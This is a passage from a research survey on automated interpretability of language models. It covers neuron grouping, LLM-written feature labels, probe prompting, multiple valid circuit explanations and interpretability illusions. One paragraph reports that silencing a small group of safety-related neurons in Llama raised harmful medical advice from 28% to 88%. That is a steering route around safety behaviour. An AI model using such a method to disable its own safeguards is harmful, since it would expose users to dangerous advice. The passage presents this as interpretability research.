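Removing most of the other groups had little effect. The two largest effects fit the two-step route. Without the first group, the model gives the state instead of its capital. Without "Dallas Texas", it shifts towards the capitals of other states, including "Oklahoma", which could be the start of "Oklahoma City". Arora and colleagues conclude that they reproduced their earlier result without human sorting.

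They have reproduced only part of it, because the automatic grouping has no separate groups for Dallas and Texas. The neurons that recognise the city and those that represent the state seem to be in the same group, as one would expect if successive steps have similar profiles. Silencing this group shows that its neurons help select the right state, but not that the model goes from the city to the state, the step that made the question interesting.

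The Dallas question also gave clearer results than a similar question with the answer "Sacramento". Silencing the "Los Angeles California" group left "Sacramento" at 89%, compared with about 94% for most other groups. In a third question, the answer was "Atlanta", but the model was more likely to answer "Georgia". Silencing a "Georgia Savannah" group cut "Atlanta" from about 34% to 5.5% and raised "Georgia" from about 63% to 76%, although the group is described as promoting both. This can happen if both logits fall but the "Atlanta" logit falls further, because probabilities add up to 100%. Even so, a reader could not have predicted the result from the description.

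The effects were stronger in the larger model Qwen3 32B. Silencing a group labelled "Austin Dallas capital" cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%, and the model switched to tokens such as "O" and "Sac", which could begin the names of other capitals. Silencing another group cut it to 1.0%. The researchers interpret this second group as a general one for capitals, but its automatic label is "Sacramento S-capitals".

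They also applied the method to all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, using 256 groups. For 18 + 24, one group is active mainly when the sum is near 40 or 140, and another when the sum is even. Silencing the second group raised the probabilities of the odd answers 41 and 43 from almost zero to 2.8% and 1.5%, which suggests that the group normally helps rule out odd numbers. But neither silencing nor doubling any single group changed the most likely answer, 42. This fits earlier evidence that the model adds by combining many rough rules, none of which is essential.

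Finally, Arora and colleagues tested whether the groups could steer longer answers. They used a request to which Llama gave harmful medical advice 28% of the time, and formed 20 groups of neurons from more than 150 variants of it. They silenced or doubled each group's activity while the model wrote 50 answers. Silencing a group of 13 neurons that they had labelled as redirecting to safety raised the rate of harmful advice to 88%, and doubling its activity lowered the rate to 20%. Silencing the group also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

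The groups can therefore change the model's behaviour, but their labels do not reliably predict the direction of the change. Silencing a group labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered the rate of harmful answers to zero, and doubling it raised the rate to 38%. The correlation across variants of the request also failed to predict this direction, since harmful answers had been less common when the group's attribution was higher.

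### Grouping from written descriptions alone

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a much simpler approach. They started from attribution graphs of transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they gave GPT-5 mini five texts that activate it and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. The language model wrote a short description of each feature, then sorted the descriptions into groups.

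To sort the features, the model first forms groups from the 50 with the most influence on the output. It then goes through the rest in batches, adding each feature to a group or leaving it out. Finally, it merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones. Its input also includes the prompt and the three most likely answers, but not a feature's layer, position in the text or connections to other features. Sorting costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with nearly 600.

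Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs. In one test, a language model received a description of each group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In a second test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Grouping | Correct feature chosen | Correct texts chosen |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
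| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic and manual groups score nearly the same in the second column of results, and the first column is biased in favour of the automatic groups. Those groups consist of features with similar descriptions, and the test measures whether a feature's description fits its group. The wrong options were also features that the grouping had left out. The automatic method leaves out mostly irrelevant features, which are easy to reject, whereas people may leave out relevant ones because there are too many to sort.

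The evidence from capitals is stronger. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas question, half about American states and half about countries, and their method produced a group for the unstated middle step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that the method had not grouped, and in the third it contained none. Silencing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling them raised it, which shows that their features mattered. The labels alone prove little, because a language model that reads "Dallas" could easily come up with the label "Texas" on its own.

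*ADAG* doesn't report a comparable count of how often its groups isolate the middle step. On the Dallas question, the simpler method did better in one respect. It separates Texas from Dallas because their features respond to different words, whereas a complete trace from input to output might make them look alike.

The same method failed on arithmetic. On about 200 addition problems, it produced 1,885 groups of features. For 65% of the groups, the label described something visible in the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and for 29% it described a number to be output. Only 12 groups, less than 1%, had a label that described a step in the calculation. Yet on a sample of 20 graphs, a language model matched features to these groups 87% of the time. A high score therefore shows that the features in a group belong together, but the label may still fail to explain what they do.

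*ADAG*'s better results on addition may owe as much to observing units on many examples of the task as to tracing their causes and effects. The clearest evidence came from plotting each group's attribution over all 10,000 problems. Ameisen and colleagues had likewise identified addition features by plotting their activations. Several of *ADAG*'s written labels, such as "correct addition sums", are also too vague to explain anything.

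Patel and colleagues also applied their method to Gemma's neurons, using graphs they built with the ADAG code. The method grouped only 22% of the neurons, compared with 60% of transcoder features, and sometimes missed the middle step. For a question about Burlington, it found Vermont among the features but not among the neurons. The researchers suggest that many neurons don't represent one clean concept. Another possible explanation is that activating texts are poor evidence for neurons in particular, since descriptions based on them had already missed the role of several neurons in subject-verb agreement. Labelling the same neurons by their attribution profiles would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not try it.

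### Comparing features across related prompts

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) groups features by how they respond when the prompt changes. A language model suggests concepts related to the original prompt and writes 5 to 10 new prompts that keep its structure but change its content, for example by replacing Texas with California. Each feature's activations on these prompts determine its category. A feature that keeps peaking on the same content word is a detector for that word. One that peaks on words such as "is" or "the", just before a particular word, is an output feature such as "say Austin". Features in a third category are active across a whole phrase and seem to represent a relationship, such as being the capital of something.

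This can correct a misleading label. One feature was automatically labeled "AssemblyCulture", but on the new prompts it behaved like a feature related to Texas. The text that activated it most strongly was a Texas government document.

Birardi compared the Dallas question with one about Oakland, whose answer is Sacramento. Of 39 features from the Dallas graph, 25 behaved the same way for Oakland. Their average layer was 6.3, compared with 16.4 for the features that did not transfer. He concludes that early layers have general features for questions of this kind and late layers have features for particular answers. This is plausible but rests on one pair of questions. His rules also count a feature as an output feature only if it is in layer 7 or later, so the concentration of output features in late layers is partly a result of those rules.

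The method shortens the work on a graph from about two hours to between 10 and 20 minutes. On one of Birardi's five prompts, about Michael Jordan, features in the same group peaked on the same word more consistently than features grouped by geometric similarity (0.425 versus 0.183). But the rules use these peaks to form the groups, so a higher score is expected. Birardi did not silence any features and describes his evidence as correlational. Testing whether the answer depends on the features would require changing the features themselves, because changing the prompt only shows which ones vary together.

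### When tracing is worth the cost

All of these methods require some tracing, because each starts by using an attribution graph to select the units to label. Tracing takes less computation than it sounds. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four graphics processors, or less than nine seconds of processor time per problem. Attribution profiles also require further backward passes, a set of related prompts and many candidate descriptions for each group.

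Someone who wants to know whether a model passes through a nameable intermediate idea may not need that extra work. Features for Texas respond to the word "Texas", so their activating texts are enough to identify them, at a cost of a few cents. Because the labels cost so little, Patel and colleagues could label 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, and they had another model select ten for human review. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although nothing in the prompt referred to water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

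Profiles are more useful when units with similar causes have opposite effects. Neurons that suppress southern capitals can be active on the same words as neurons that promote them, so a reader who looked only at the activating texts might group them together. Profiles should also help with neurons whose activating texts have no clear theme, and with units whose causes or effects are far away in the text.

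A direct comparison of the two kinds of label on the same neurons is missing. The scores so far mostly measure how well a label matches the evidence behind it, and the addition groups show that a label can match its evidence without explaining anything. A better test would be to give people both kinds of label and have them predict how the model's answer changes when the group is silenced.

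## Small logic networks with many equally accurate explanations

Several labels can fit the same evidence about a unit equally well, and in a large model nobody can list them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to list and check a very large number of candidate explanations. They wanted to know whether the usual tests would leave only one.

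The main example is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each. An explanation consists of an algorithm built from logic gates (such as AND and OR) and a location in the network for each gate.

### Two ways to search for an explanation

Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did for the name task. To follow this approach, Méloux and colleagues tested every subset of units and connections with everything else removed. They kept the circuits with a circuit error of zero, meaning those that agree with the full network on every input.

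They then looked for a logic gate to describe each unit. They counted activations above a chosen cut-off as 1 and those below it as 0. An interpretation is consistent if applying the gate to the earlier units' values always gives the later unit's value.

Other researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. They use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. For the description to be correct, changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same result as changing the corresponding units in the network.

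One algorithm for XOR is (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2). If the inputs are 0 and 1, it gives 1. If we replace the value of "x1 AND x2" with the value it has when both inputs are 1, the algorithm gives 0. If a hidden unit stands for "x1 AND x2", patching in its activation from the run with two 1s should also change the network's answer to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the algorithm and the network agree. XOR has four possible inputs, so each variable has 4 × 4 = 16 tests, and Méloux and colleagues required a perfect score.

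A search of one XOR network found 85 circuits with no errors. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500. A separate test started from algorithms and tried only two candidates on this network. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

### Two readings of one hidden unit

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. The circuit has two units in its second hidden layer, which we can call p and q. Their cut-offs for p imply the following activations:

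| Inputs | Activation of p | Value with a cut-off of 0.151 | Value with a cut-off of 0.397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 0 and one 1 | below 0.151 | 0 | 0 |
| Both 0 | between 0.151 and 0.397 | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | above 0.397 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower cut-off, p means "the inputs are equal", and the output unit can get the answer by reversing p. With the higher cut-off, p means "both inputs are 1", and q holds the answer, so the output unit can copy q without using p. Both accounts are correct for all four inputs, but they give p different causes and effects.

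Patching can distinguish the two readings. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and we give p the activation it has when both inputs are 0. If p means "equal", its value rises from 0 to 1 and the answer should change. If p means "both are 1", its value is 0 in both runs and the answer should stay the same. The consistency test cannot detect this difference because it never changes an activation.

The interchange test changes activations, and in the full network it supports "equal". But q passed it in the same role, so the test doesn't show which of the two units holds the result.

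The large counts also exaggerate the disagreement. The 24 interpretations give the units only six different sets of values. The remaining differences are between gates that agree on every combination of values the four inputs can produce. For example, two interpretations describe p as "both are 1" but compute it from the earlier units with different gates. Such gates could still give different predictions if someone changed the earlier units.

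### Larger networks

When the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing valid. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Méloux and colleagues had to skip the densest circuits, so the full number of interpretations is higher.

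Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond four did not clearly reduce it further. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers were small enough to search, and they contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the problem persists in a network with a more realistic task. They counted only circuits and did not examine their interpretations.

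### Interchangeable neurons in language models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model's behaviour, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) did this with groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets each, using questions with an unstated middle step. In a question about *The Lion King*, the middle step is identifying the main character, Simba, and the answer is Scar.

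For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a simpler question whose answer was the middle step. Across three small models, this made the model prefer the middle step to the correct answer in 28 of 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons never did. The full group was seldom necessary. For example, four neurons were enough for the *Lion King* question in one of the models. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference.

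This does not necessarily mean that the models contain rival mechanisms, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Any subset with a large enough combined effect could change the preference, even if the model normally uses all 12 neurons. That would also explain why separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident (13 of 15 cases) than when it was more confident (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so he treats this comparison as exploratory.

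Activations from an unrelated question also substantially lowered the model's preference for the correct answer, so part of the effect was unspecific. The experiment therefore does not show that these neurons represent only the middle step.

### Patching a direction that the model does not use

Networks can spread a variable over many units, so researchers often patch a direction, a weighted mixture of units. Distributed alignment search uses gradients to find a direction that, when patched, changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching such a direction can produce the predicted change by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

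Their example has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h1 = x
h2 = 0
h3 = x
y = 2h2 + h3

The network copies x to y through h3. Unit h1 varies with x but has no connection to the output. Unit h2 is connected to the output but is always 0. Now suppose we patch an equal mixture of h1 and h2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
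| x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, mixture patched from x = 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The sum of h1 and h2 has to rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to each. The output becomes 5, as if the mixture stored x, although h3 has not changed. Patching h1 or h2 alone would not change the output. Patching the mixture does, because h1 differs between the runs and h2 can affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the name task. They searched an MLP layer for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. The layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its activation dimensions have no effect on the stream. When they removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions,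 the reduction fell to 13.5%. In a similar test on a direction in the residual stream, the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a correct description of a network can include such directions.

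They applied the same test to h3, the unit that really carries x, and the correct direction looked like an illusion. After they removed the part that doesn't affect the output, patching the remainder gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original change.

This calculation depends on Wu and colleagues' choice not to rescale the remaining direction to length 1. They say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this example it restores the full effect. It also restores the full effect for the misleading mixture, which keeps 40% without rescaling. The test therefore fails to pick out the correct direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

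Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their small example, because a change of coordinates would give the mixture the role of h3. They consider the distinction meaningful in GPT-2, where a similar change would have to mix activations from different parts of the model.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts of the model contribute to this choice, so one part can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, this rate was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. Both groups agree that GPT-2 does not mainly represent the order of the names in this layer. A successful patch along a learned direction is weak evidence about a unit's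 normal role unless other tests support it.

### When any mapping is allowed

A network might also store information nonlinearly, in a way that no single direction can capture. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers can use any reversible function to translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it.

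The proof requires that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. It also requires that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.

If the XOR network's four inputs produce four different hidden states, a flexible enough function can work like a lookup table and assign each state any label, including the value of a variable that the network never computes. When a patch creates a new combination of labels, the function can map that combination to whichever state produces the answer the algorithm requires.

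Sutter and colleagues trained functions of this kind on a version of the name task. In their algorithm, one variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them. They even achieved perfect alignment with models that had random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the trained function must have supplied much of the computation.

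Simpler functions followed the model's actual ability more closely. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complicated function fitted almost perfectly throughout training, while a linear function's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned, though it was sometimes higher than the model's. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to see the linear function's closer match as support for linear representation, but could not justify this formally.

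### Ways to choose among explanations

One response is to accept several explanations if they are equally useful. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which has two formulations with different basic quantities but identical predictions. Accepting several explanations means no longer claiming to know what a particular unit does. It also requires deciding which predictions matter, since the two readings of p agree on every ordinary input but not on the effect of a patch. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in circuit analysis and reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so picking whichever one is convenient could lead to wrong predictions.

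Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but simplicity did not single out one explanation in the logic networks. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an otherwise equal explanation. Allowing only linear mappings would exclude the lookup tables that Sutter and colleagues constructed, but it would also miss any information the network stores nonlinearly.

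Testing explanations on new inputs is more promising for large models. When Sutter and colleagues trained their function on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, so it had partly memorised the training names. This test cannot help with XOR because the researchers had already used all four inputs.

Researchers can also add more interventions. When a network has two redundant pathways, a circuit with only one of them can pass a faithfulness test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that also requiring the explanation to predict the effects of changing single components leaves only one explanation in that case. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for every part of the network or justify leaving it out. Useful partial explanations may fail this stricter standard. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic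 Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the strict equivalence in causal abstraction makes partial or imperfect explanations hard to reason about.

Two further criteria are that a circuit should be similar across examples of one task and different for unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits of large components, such as whole MLP layers, meet only the first criterion, because they contain largely the same layers for every task, while circuits of neurons meet only the second. Requiring both would reject many circuits of either size. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also requires stability, because replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. A circuit that passes is less likely to depend on the chosen examples, but when several circuits are valid, a stable method could still return the same one every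 time.

The remaining approach is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and report how much it varies with the data and the method. This gives up a single definite answer, but it shows how often each part of a circuit appears. It does not remove the ambiguity in the logic networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which comes from limited data, from non-identifiability, where the criteria allow several answers. For XOR, Méloux and colleagues had tested all possible inputs, so more data could not have reduced the number of explanations.
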